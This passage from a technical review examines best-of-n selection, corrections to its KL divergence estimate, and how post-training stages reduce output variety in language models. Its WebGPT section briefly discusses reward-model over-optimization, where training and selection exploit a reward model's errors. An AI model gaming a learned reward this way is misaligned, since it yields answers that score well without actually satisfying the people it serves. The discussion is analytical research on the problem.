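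The estimate never exceeds the standard formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL divergence, which would make it a safe correction. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimator assumes that no two texts have the same score. In the pass-or-fail example, every text has a tiny probability, so the estimate would be 1.84 nats and miss the effect of tied scores.

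One of their simulations uses a model with five possible answers. The best answer has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are about equally likely. The true KL divergence levels off early, near log 4 or 1.4 nats, because best-of-n keeps returning the best of the four common answers. It rises again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer starts to appear, eventually reaching 9.2 nats. The standard formula shows neither the plateau nor the second rise. The average estimate follows both closely, though individual estimates vary a lot when a rare answer may or may not appear.

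The group also tested four prompts on Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-tuned open model from Google, at temperature 1. Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", allowed little variation in the response. For both, the standard formula gave a value that was clearly too high once the number of samples reached about 20, while the estimate stayed close to a tighter upper bound based on the probability of the top-scoring response. The other two prompts asked for more open answers, such as three tips for staying healthy.

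Beirami and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked. Their scoring rule also tends to produce a large gap, as in the toy policy, because they scored each response by the model's own log-probability, so the most common response always ranked highest. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short responses. The tests show that the error occurs in a real model at ordinary values of n, but four prompts on a 9-billion-parameter model can't show how common it is.

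The KL divergence is easier to measure for rewind-and-repeat, which draws samples until one reaches a score threshold. If a single sample reaches the threshold with probability w, the divergence is exactly log(1/w), whether or not answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the number of draws alone gives an unbiased estimate, so token probabilities aren't needed. If the rule stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M−1), or zero if the first draw succeeds.

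### Reward-against-KL plots

Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. For the trained model, they sample responses and average the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's. This estimate accounts for repeats, but the standard formula for best-of-n does not.

Suppose reinforcement learning changes the toy policy into one that always gives the common answer, and that this answer scores best. Best-of-16 does the same in all but one batch in ten quadrillion. The two policies are practically identical and earn the same reward, but the plot overstates best-of-16's divergence from the original policy, placing it at 1.84 nats and the trained model at 0.11.

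Beirami and colleagues therefore call published curves for best-of-n conservative, since the true curves are at least as good. The correction strengthens the finding of several earlier papers that best-of-n matches or beats reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence.

The error matters more when someone uses the plot to set a limit on optimization. Suppose true quality starts to fall at 64 samples. The turning point appears on the plot at 3.17 nats, even if the model repeats itself so much that selection has shifted its output distribution by only half a nat. A developer who then let a reinforcement learning run reach 3.17 nats would apply far more optimization than the best-of-n experiment tested.

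OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning could typically take its summarization models to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to get that far. This figure is also correct only if no samples repeat. If the top-scoring answer has a probability above about 1 in 22,000, best-of-n can't reach 10 nats with any number of samples. OpenAI also warned that "not all nats are equal" and that best-of-n is more efficient per nat when the KL divergence is small.

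Comparisons between sampling policies can mislead in a similar way, because a varied base model and a repetitive tuned model are plotted at the same horizontal position whenever n is the same, although selection may have changed the base model's outputs much more. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the error, because the standard formula never underestimates the KL divergence, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. If a model always gives the same text on half the prompts and never repeats itself on the rest, the true average KL divergence for best-of-16 is 0.92 nats, half the standard figure.

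These errors are negligible for many long responses because their exact texts almost never repeat. The errors are largest for short answers and for longer ones that the model gives almost word for word every time.

### Is best-of-n close to optimal?

Gui and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest win rate against the original model multiplies each output's probability by e^(c × q), where q is the output's score quantile and c sets the strength. Best-of-n multiplies it by n × q^(n−1) and wins nearly as often. The gap is largest with two samples, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%.

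The proof assumes that scores are continuous, which rules out repeats. Gui and colleagues call this assumption mild because a model has a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability. That is reasonable for most long responses, but if one response has a probability of 0.9, samples will often repeat it no matter how many others are possible.

But repeats don't necessarily make best-of-n a poor choice. Beirami and colleagues tested a model with three answers, which had probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. When they used the true KL divergence, best-of-n was still very close to optimal. In the toy policy whose common answer scores best, best-of-16 wins 55% of the time, the most any policy can achieve. Its true KL divergence is only 0.11 nats. If it were plotted at 1.84 nats, it would look far worse than the roughly 94% that a model without repeats could achieve.

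Even with the KL divergence corrected, repeats lower the win rate. At 0.11 nats, the toy policy wins 55% of the time, while a policy without repeats could win about 63%. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general, so that repeats never raise best-of-n above the curve it would follow without them.

Direct estimates of KL divergence for trained models have weaknesses too. Gui and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with several direct preference methods and estimated each version's divergence from the original. Some versions produced responses nearly twice as long as the original model's, but the estimates did not reflect this. They point out that the estimate relies on a limited set of samples from a distribution over an enormous number of texts. Replacing the standard formula with a better figure would put best-of-n and trained models on the same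 scale, but that scale would still be a rough guide to how much the text has changed.

### Selecting from a tuned model

The KL divergence of best-of-n measures the distance from the sampling policy, usually a model that developers have already tuned. The total distance from the base model also has to include that tuning. The following split comes directly from the definition of KL divergence, not from the papers above.

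For any answer, the selected policy's probability divided by the base model's equals selected over tuned, times tuned over base. Taking logarithms and averaging over the selected answers gives:

KL(selected, base) = KL(selected, tuned) + average of log(tuned / base) over the selected answers

The standard formula bounds only the selection step, KL(selected, tuned). The other term resembles the KL divergence between the tuned and base models, but it averages only over the answers that selection returns rather than everything the tuned model writes, so the two can differ by a large amount.

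Suppose the toy policy is the tuned model, and the base model gave the common answer with probability 0.1 and each rare answer with probability 0.009. Tuning made the common answer nine times as likely and each rare answer a ninth as likely, so log(tuned / base) is 2.20 for the common answer and −2.20 for each rare one. The KL divergence between the tuned and base models is 1.76 nats. Adding the standard figure for best-of-16 would give 3.59 nats.

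If the common answer scores best, the true total is 0.11 + 2.20, or about 2.30 nats. Selection and tuning push in the same direction, but tuning had already caused nearly all of the shift. If the common answer scores worst, the total is 1.50 − 1.38, or only 0.11 nats. Selection favours the rare answers that tuning had suppressed, so it brings the outputs most of the way back to the base model.

A small KL divergence for the selection step is therefore no evidence that the final outputs are close to the base model's. A collapsed model can have a small selection step because tuning has already moved it so far from the base model. Researchers with access to both models can estimate the second term by averaging log(tuned / base) over the selected responses.

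### Texts and meanings

So far, two answers have counted as the same only if their texts are identical. Semantic duplicates, which express the same meaning in different words, therefore count as different answers. As a result, the standard formula can be accurate for texts and still overstate how much selection has changed the meaning of the model's answers. The data-processing inequality that Mroueh uses for scores also applies to meanings, although this extension is a further derivation.

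Mapping each text to its meaning can't increase the KL divergence between the selected and original outputs. The divergence over meanings is therefore at most the divergence over texts, which is at most the value given by the standard formula. The difference between the divergence over texts and the divergence over meanings is the average divergence within each meaning, which measures how much selection has changed the choice of wording once the meaning is fixed.

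If the toy policy's common answer is split into 900 paraphrases, as before, all 1,000 texts are equally likely, and the true KL divergence over texts for best-of-16 is almost exactly the standard 1.84 nats. If every paraphrase also scores above every rare answer, the divergence over meanings is still 0.11 nats, and the remaining 1.73 nats come from choosing one wording over another.

If the paraphrases all score below the rare answers, selection changes the meaning, and the divergence over meanings is 1.50 nats. If the paraphrases are spread evenly through the ranking, best-of-16 returns the common meaning about 90% of the time, the same as a single sample. The divergence over meanings is then about 0.18 nats, all of it from changes in which rare answers appear.

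Neither figure is right for every purpose. A shift in wording can matter, for example if selection makes responses longer or more flattering without changing their main point. A low divergence over texts limits the change in every other property of the output, including meaning, length and tone, but a high one doesn't show which of these has changed or whether a reader would notice.

The divergence over meanings is also harder to measure. It depends on how finely someone groups the texts, and merging groups can lower it but never raise it. Automatic grouping makes mistakes. Token probabilities give the probability of one text, but the probability of a meaning is the sum over all its wordings, so a researcher has to estimate it by sampling. For a meaning that appears once in a thousand responses, this takes thousands of samples per prompt.

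## Controlled comparisons: how much variety post-training removes, and at which stage

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early and widely repeated report, attributed mode collapse to the wrong part of post-training. In this forum post, a researcher who writes as janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older base model. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept returning the same template about there being no one answer, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Davinci gave the numbers nearly equal probabilities, with a slight preference for 42.

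The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later Conjecture post, says OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The same post repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'.

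One commenter objected that the entropy of a single token can miss repetition that readers notice. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally over-optimized for positive sentiment, so that its stories all led to a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model could have many likely words at each step and still always reach the wedding. The episode suggests that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model without any reinforcement learning. But a few prompts to commercial models can't show how much each stage of training contributes, which requires checkpoints from known points in training.

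### Supervised tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison of supervised tuning, RLHF and best-of-n in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. For RLHF, they trained the supervised model further against the reward model, using PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and a KL penalty. For best-of-16, they used the reward model to choose among 16 samples from the unchanged supervised model. They also ran similar experiments on five sizes of OPT, another open model from Meta.

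To measure variety per prompt, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and compared summaries of the same post. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary per post and compared summaries of different posts. A model that steers every output to the same subject, such as a wedding party, would score low on both measures. The table gives mean embedding distances for three of the OPT models, averaged over three ways of restricting the training data.

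| OPT model | Per prompt, supervised | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, supervised | Across prompts, RLHF | Across prompts, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

RLHF cut the distance per prompt in the largest model from 0.45 to 0.06. If every pair of summaries were equally similar, the Vendi score would fall from about 6.2 effective samples to 1.4. The adjusted distinct n-gram score fell from 0.79 to 0.07, so the RLHF model repeated its wording as well as its meaning. The LLaMA models showed the same pattern on both measures. Kirk and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether sentences from different outputs contradict or imply one another. RLHF made little difference to LLaMA on that measure but sharply lowered the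 OPT scores.

Variety across prompts fell much less. The drop is small and disappears in the largest OPT model, though Kirk and colleagues call it the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes outputs more alike even when the prompts differ. The reward model alone does not explain the drop in the smaller models, because best-of-16 used the same kind of reward model and its variety across prompts stayed close to the supervised model's. Kirk and colleagues did not measure variety per prompt for best-of-16, which would have required drawing 16 batches for every post.

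For instruction following, they tested existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had also tuned LLaMA 7B, and found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect their measures work better on short outputs than on long ones. RLHF also lengthened the responses, which complicates the comparison.

With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarization but lost to it at instruction following. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised models may be the better choice for rejection sampling, where variety matters. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results from larger models at ByteDance, with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF, and the trained model was only about as good as best-of-5 from the supervised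 one.

Neither group measured the base model's variety, so their comparisons can't show what supervised tuning had already removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could start from the base model because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released checkpoints from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and six come from two product lines, Think and Instruct, each with a checkpoint after supervised tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

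Think models write out a chain of thought before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. The supervised data for the Think models was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models' supervised data was about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both kinds of model then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

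The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, mathematics and other reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. For most tasks, the group used about 500 prompts and drew 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6. They removed the chains of thought before measuring diversity, so the results describe only the final answers. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance as percentages of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

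| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure of −38 is a net result. The developers started Instruct's supervised stage from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%, and training on the broader data restored 24 points. DPO then removed almost as much again.

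On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in 16 samples to about 1.8. The starting score varied a lot by task. For story writing, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it fell from 2.1 for the base model to 1.3 for the final Think model.

Wording, by contrast, often became more varied. On PRISM, the set of value-laden questions, the adjusted distinct n-gram figure rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in story writing and on most other open-ended tasks. On GSM8K, however, the n-gram figure fell too, from 0.45 to 0.32. Where the measures diverge, counting exact duplicates would reveal little of the lost variety.

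The effect of each stage also varies widely between tasks, so the 15-task average doesn't show which stage is responsible for the loss of variety on a particular kind of task. In the Instruct line, supervised tuning removed 73% of the base model's variety on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but only 8% on TruthfulQA. DPO removed 63% on CRUXEval, which asks for the output of short programs. On GSM8K, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

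Which stage removes the most variety depends on the pipeline. Kirk's team saw reinforcement learning remove most of a supervised model's variety, while in Olmo 3 it hardly changed average variety. The two procedures had little in common. Kirk's team optimized a learned reward model on short summaries, with a KL penalty, directly after tuning on human-written text. The Olmo developers rewarded checkable answers without a KL penalty, after earlier stages had already narrowed both model lines.

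### Narrow teacher data

Supervised tuning trains a model to give example answers a higher probability. If the examples come from two teachers that each answer consistently, a well-fitted student will do the same. Karouzos and colleagues offer this as the reason for Think's early loss of variety, and several facts support it. The loss appears on all 15 tasks, from 45% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, to 80% on XSum, a news summarization set. Variety partly recovered when the developers switched to more sources. Kirk's supervised models, tuned on summaries by many people, kept an embedding distance of 0.45 or more.

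However, the comparison does not isolate the number of teachers, because Instruct's data also dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that any second round of training might have restored some variety to a collapsed model. The broader data also made little difference to the final level, with Instruct finishing at 34% of the base model's variety and Think at 38%. The researchers conclude that data composition affects when and how sharply variety falls, but perhaps not the level it falls to.

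They also tested whether writing out a chain of thought makes outputs less varied. They ran the Think checkpoints with an empty reasoning section, forcing a direct answer. For most tasks, variety did not recover, as they concluded, but their summarization figures are an exception. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, winning 13% of comparisons with reference summaries, down from 38%, so some of the extra variety probably came from bad summaries.

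### The KL-regularized objective

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the usual reinforcement learning objective is maximized by a concentrated distribution of outputs, so even an algorithm that optimizes it perfectly will lose variety.

Under the exponential tilt, the optimal odds between answers A and B are their original odds multiplied by e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B)), where 1/β is the weight of the KL penalty. Kirk's team used a weight of 0.05, so β was 20. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 485 million. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, but the objective pushes them toward it.

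Equal rewards don't help much either. Suppose a base model gives a common correct answer with probability 0.09, a rare correct answer with probability 0.01, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If both correct answers earn the same reward and the KL penalty is weak, their probabilities rise to about 0.9 and 0.1. The common answer is still nine times as likely as the rare one, because the objective doesn't reward making them more equal. GX-Chen's group finds that weak penalties and equal checkable rewards produce concentrated target distributions under both directions of KL divergence. By contrast, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticizes reverse KL, the usual direction, as "mode-seeking" and proposes using other divergences.

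*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because every answer that starts with a positive probability keeps one. The mathematics is correct, but best-of-n can select only from the n answers sampled, and an answer whose odds have fallen by a factor of 485 million will not appear in any realistic batch.

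*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximization itself and treats the KL penalty as a restraint that developers must tune carefully. This disagreement is partly about wording, since the tilt contains both a reward that concentrates probability and a penalty that limits the concentration. On either account, a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to its varied starting point.

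Kirk's team tested this by training LLaMA with several penalty weights. Heavier penalties lowered variety per prompt instead of raising it, and generally made the summaries worse. The team offers no explanation, but one possibility is that the runs had not come close to the optimum the theory describes.

The Olmo results only partly fit these theories. Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of variety, although it has no reward to maximize. It also minimizes forward KL divergence from the training data to the model, which is usually thought to preserve variety, so a narrow dataset can outweigh the choice of divergence. The reinforcement learning stages had no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety. On GSM8K, four RL-Zero models kept an embedding distance of 0.11 to 0.14 among their correct answers, against 0.135 for the base model. This roughly matches the equal-rewards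 example, in which the odds between correct answers should not change. The final Think model's distance of 0.05 must have another cause. Longer training might also have narrowed the models further.

The word "collapse" may overstate the effect on selection, because the same tilt leaves the spread of rewards unchanged when scores are Gaussian.

### DPO's gradient

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen response in a pair and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the gap in favor of the chosen response grows. The loss has no term that keeps good responses outside the pair from losing probability. In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each response, the probability taken from a rejected response is divided among the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so common responses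 gain most of it.

Two 2025 papers that Karouzos and colleagues cite describe related faults in real DPO training. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma et al.) finds that the DPO gradient suppresses rejected responses, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al.) finds that probability can shift to responses nobody intended to favour.

Karouzos and colleagues use DPO's gradient to explain why Instruct lost 23 points from DPO and Think only 4. In a collapsed model, the chosen and rejected responses both lie near its usual answer, so their gradients largely cancel. If a model's outputs still vary, DPO has more responses to make less likely.

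The individual tasks in the Instruct line mostly fit this account. On four tasks (two mathematics sets, CRUXEval and TruthfulQA), supervised tuning removed 10% or less of the variety, and DPO removed another 42 to 63 points. On tasks where supervised tuning removed more than half, DPO removed at most 13 points. The clear exception is GSM8K, where DPO increased variety. Across all 15 tasks, the two losses correlate at about −0.75. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model can't lose variety it no longer has, and any method that pushes models towards a common floor would produce a similar pattern. The stage data therefore support the claim that DPO removes the variety that earlier stages leave, but they are weak evidence that the gradient is the reason.

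### Chat templates

A chat program wraps each prompt in a template whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters the same tasks with the full template and as plain text. Each model's weights stayed the same, so any difference comes from the format.

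Plain text gave more varied outputs than the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On ROCStory, a story-completion set, mean embedding distance for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with plain text. When 1,024 random news items were requested in each format, almost all of those produced with the template were about science, while the plain prompt also produced sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the difference. The gap also persisted across several sizes of Qwen3.

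Janus had noticed something similar in text-davinci-002. Questions and instructions were the most likely to produce a stock reply. A prompt formatted as a Python session produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers, but the distribution was less even when the same code was embedded in a chat.

A template can only have this effect on a model that has learned to associate it with a certain kind of answer, so it is better understood as triggering behavior learned in tuning than as a separate cause. The effect evidently does not require preference tuning, because one of the five models, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had only supervised tuning, and its embedding distance on ROCStory also rose without the template, from 0.39 to 0.56.

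The finding conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' claim that developers can't address the collapse at inference time alone. Their test removed the chain of thought but kept the chat template, so it doesn't rule out a recovery like the one Yun's group saw. But prompting a tuned model in plain text also moves it away from the format it learned, and the more varied stories may be worse. The Olmo data can't show how much of the 62% loss depends on the template.

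### The quality-control objection

Some researchers think these losses are less serious than they sound, because a base model's variety includes wrong answers, rambling and text that ignores the prompt. Tuning is meant to remove these, and removing them lowers every measure of variety. Karouzos and colleagues associate the view that the loss is just quality control with Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). They also cite Shypula and colleagues' *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs.

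The objection applies especially to best-of-n, which discards low-scoring answers anyway. Suppose a base model gives 16 different answers, of which four are good, and a tuned model gives only six different answers, all good. The tuned model is less varied by any general measure, but it gives a reward model more good answers to choose from.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection that tuning reduces diversity only by removing errors, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance among all samples and again among only the correct ones. If the objection were right, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same. The share of the drop in distance that remained when only correct answers were counted was 83% on IFEval and between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks, but less than 10% on HumanEval. They conclude that tuning both removes errors and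 makes correct answers more alike, in proportions that depend on the task.

For MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the paper reports that 38% of the drop was real narrowing, but its published averages suggest about 65%. Average distance fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all of Think's answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among the correct ones, so the drop among correct answers was about 65% as large. A measure based on program structure also suggests substantial narrowing, as the average difference between correct solutions fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

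The HumanEval result is fragile for another reason. The base model passed fewer than one in five attempts, so it has few correct answers, and they probably come from the easier problems. A model that also solves harder problems is therefore compared on a different set of problems.

In absolute terms, the base model's correct mathematical answers had little variety to lose. About 8.5 of its 16 GSM8K samples were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 effective answers. The final Think and Instruct models got about 15 right, which amounted to at most 1.6 effective answers.

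For stories and value-laden questions, no checker can tell how much of the lost variety was errors and how much was valid alternatives. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so much of the lost variety may have been bad writing. On PRISM's value-laden questions, the judge also preferred the tuned models in over 90% of comparisons, though both model lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Better quality is a weaker justification for that loss, because legitimate opinions can disappear along with poor answers.

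A model can lose variety without gaining quality. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the RL-Zero model trained with general rewards lost half of the base model's embedding distance and won 77% of comparisons against the base model. Another RL-Zero model, trained to follow formatting instructions, lost almost as much but won only 33%.

### What sameness does to voting

Majority voting gives a first indication of how these differences affect repeated sampling. It draws 16 solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, without using a reward model. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%, and the RL-Zero models' accuracy by 22 to 26 points. The final Think model gained 0.4 points, from 93.0% to 93.4%.

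For every model, at least one of 16 samples was correct on 94% to 97% of the problems, so even a perfect selector could have added only about four points to Think's score. This limit is a simpler explanation for Think's tiny gain than the one Karouzos and colleagues give, which is that its correct answers were nearly identical.

They therefore also compared two models with equal accuracy on MATH-Algebra, a harder set. RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without its chain of thought both solved about 49% of problems with one sample. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for Think. Correct solutions from RL-Zero-Math were also about twice as far apart in embedding space as those from Think.

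This is better evidence that similar outputs limit the gain, although the variety that matters is probably in the model's mistakes. Correct solutions to an algebra problem all add votes to the same final answer, however differently they reach it. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one on a problem and the errors are scattered, but it can't help when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Variety among correct solutions may only be a sign that a model's mistakes vary too.

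On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% for the final Think model. Karouzos and colleagues say that the models converge on the misconception each question was designed to test. The much more varied base model also lost 1.4 points, so voting can fail this way without collapse, as long as a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

A more varied model is also not necessarily more likely to produce a correct sample. On HumanEval, the final Instruct and Think models are about equally varied by embedding distance, but Instruct's chance of producing at least one correct sample rises from 81% with one attempt to 98% with 16, while Think's rises from 88% to 96%.

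### Separating data, method and competence

The models that kept the most variety were also the least capable. RL-Zero solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems with one sample, compared with 93% for Think, and its stories were no better than the base model's. Its variety may come from skipping supervised tuning and DPO, from learning less, or from both. The algebra comparison removed the difference in accuracy by matching models on it. But this required running Think in a mode its developers had not trained it for, which may have changed how its errors repeat.

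The stage figures also depend on the order of the stages. Every Olmo product line put supervised tuning before DPO and DPO before reinforcement learning, so the later methods started from a model that had already lost variety. The small loss from DPO in Think therefore does not show that DPO would remove little variety from a base model. Separating the effects of data and method would require training the same starting model on the same responses with different methods, then repeating one method on data from more or fewer teachers. The results would apply most directly to models of about 7 billion parameters.

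Best-of-n depends on the spread of rewards, which these studies do not measure directly. Karouzos and colleagues report a similar measurement for WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, with responses scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4.1 mini. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.4 for the base model, 2.0 for the final Think model and 1.5 for the final Instruct model. Think had lost about half of the base model's embedding distance on this task, but its standard deviation was only about a sixth lower. These standard deviations combine differences between prompts with differences among samples for the same prompt, and best-of-n can use only the differences among samples.

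## Experiments that select with a learned reward model

Researchers can measure how much tuning reduces the benefit of best-of-n by sampling from a model before and after tuning, selecting from both sets with the same reward model and comparing the results. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote pages and answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They optimized against the reward model in two ways, by best-of-64 from the imitation-trained model and by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

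### Reinforcement learning and best-of-64 together

At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Selecting from the reinforcement-learning model's samples was little better than selecting from the imitation-trained model's.

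A rough calculation, not in the paper, indicates what the combination could have gained. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 68% win rate from selection corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points, and the 58% win rate from reinforcement learning to a lead of 0.32. If reinforcement learning had raised every score by 0.32 without changing the spread, best-of-64 from the reinforcement-trained model would have won 58% of comparisons against best-of-64 from the imitation-trained one. That lead would disappear if selection gained only 0.43 points on the reinforcement-trained model instead of 0.75, a reduction of a little over two fifths.

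Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons why combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection gave disappointing results. The first is over-optimization. Both methods use the same reward model, so selection may further exploit the errors that reinforcement learning has already exploited. They thought reinforcement learning was especially prone to over-optimization because most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models and best-of-n. The second reason is that reinforcement learning lowers the policy's entropy, so 64 attempts explore less.

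The experiment can't separate these explanations, because human preference would stop improving in either case. The reward model's scores could help distinguish them. If over-optimization were the cause, selection from the trained model should still raise the score about as much as before, but people would not agree that the answers had improved. If lost entropy were the cause, the score itself should rise less. It is also possible that best-of-64 nearly always found a clear, well-sourced answer, which would leave reinforcement learning little to add even if it didn't reduce variety.

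Nakano and colleagues also found that tuning the imitation-trained baseline's sampling temperature and number of training passes closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model.

### Best-of-n during reinforcement learning

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* provides a cleaner test of how lost variety affects selection. The study fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on example answers and then trained it for six passes with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from ArmoRM, an open reward model. The study treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality in both training and evaluation, so errors in the reward model could not have hidden a gain from selection.

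The reinforcement-learning model scored higher than the supervised one, but its lead shrank as n grew. First-token entropy, measured on 500 prompts, fell throughout training. Embedding distances between sampled answers also fell, for both meaning and style, so the answers became less varied beyond the first word too. A second reinforcement-learning algorithm produced the same pattern.

A shrinking lead suggests that training narrowed the spread of scores, at least near the top, as in the earlier Gaussian comparison of a tuned and an untuned model. The paper concludes that part of the improvement came from concentrating probability on good answers, which the supervised model could also find with more attempts. This conclusion fits the loss at large n that *The Best of N Worlds* reported for models trained on checkable rewards. The study can't show whether people would agree with ArmoRM's scores,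 and its main experiments used one small model.

It also proposes a mechanism for the growing confidence. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, which it uses to score every possible next token. In Pythia 2.8B, these lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 across prompts, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. When training rewards a token after one prompt, part of the update therefore favours the same token after other prompts. The model usually samples tokens that were already likely, so rewarding them makes them even more likely. The derivation covers only one part of the update and assumes that the similarities are never negative, which was true in the sample, where the lowest was 0.25.

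A tuned model's responses can still have a useful spread of scores. Aouad and colleagues paired different responses to the same prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used their 70-billion-parameter reward model to simulate noisy annotators, drawing each preference from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The simulated annotators preferred the lower-scoring response 33.6% of the time. If every response had scored the same, the figure would have been 50%. However, the group excluded pairs with identical text and did not make the same measurement on the base model.

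### Good candidates that the reward model misses

Selection can yield a small gain because the samples contain no better answer or because the reward model fails to pick the better one. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separated these cases in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by comparing a reward model's choice with the best candidate available. They drew 64 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model. The tasks were to write headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers and product recommendations suited to a particular user.

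The group measured quality with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in order, with a reference text for that user. An "oracle" used the reference to pick the response with the highest ROUGE-L, so no other selector could do better on this measure. Its choices kept improving up to 64 samples on all nine datasets. The table shows how much of the oracle's improvement over a single sample was captured by the best of four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

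| Task | Share of the available improvement captured |
|---|---|
| Short texts | Headlines 4%, paper titles 2%, tweets 8% |
| Long answers | Arts −5%, lifestyle −5%, society 0% |
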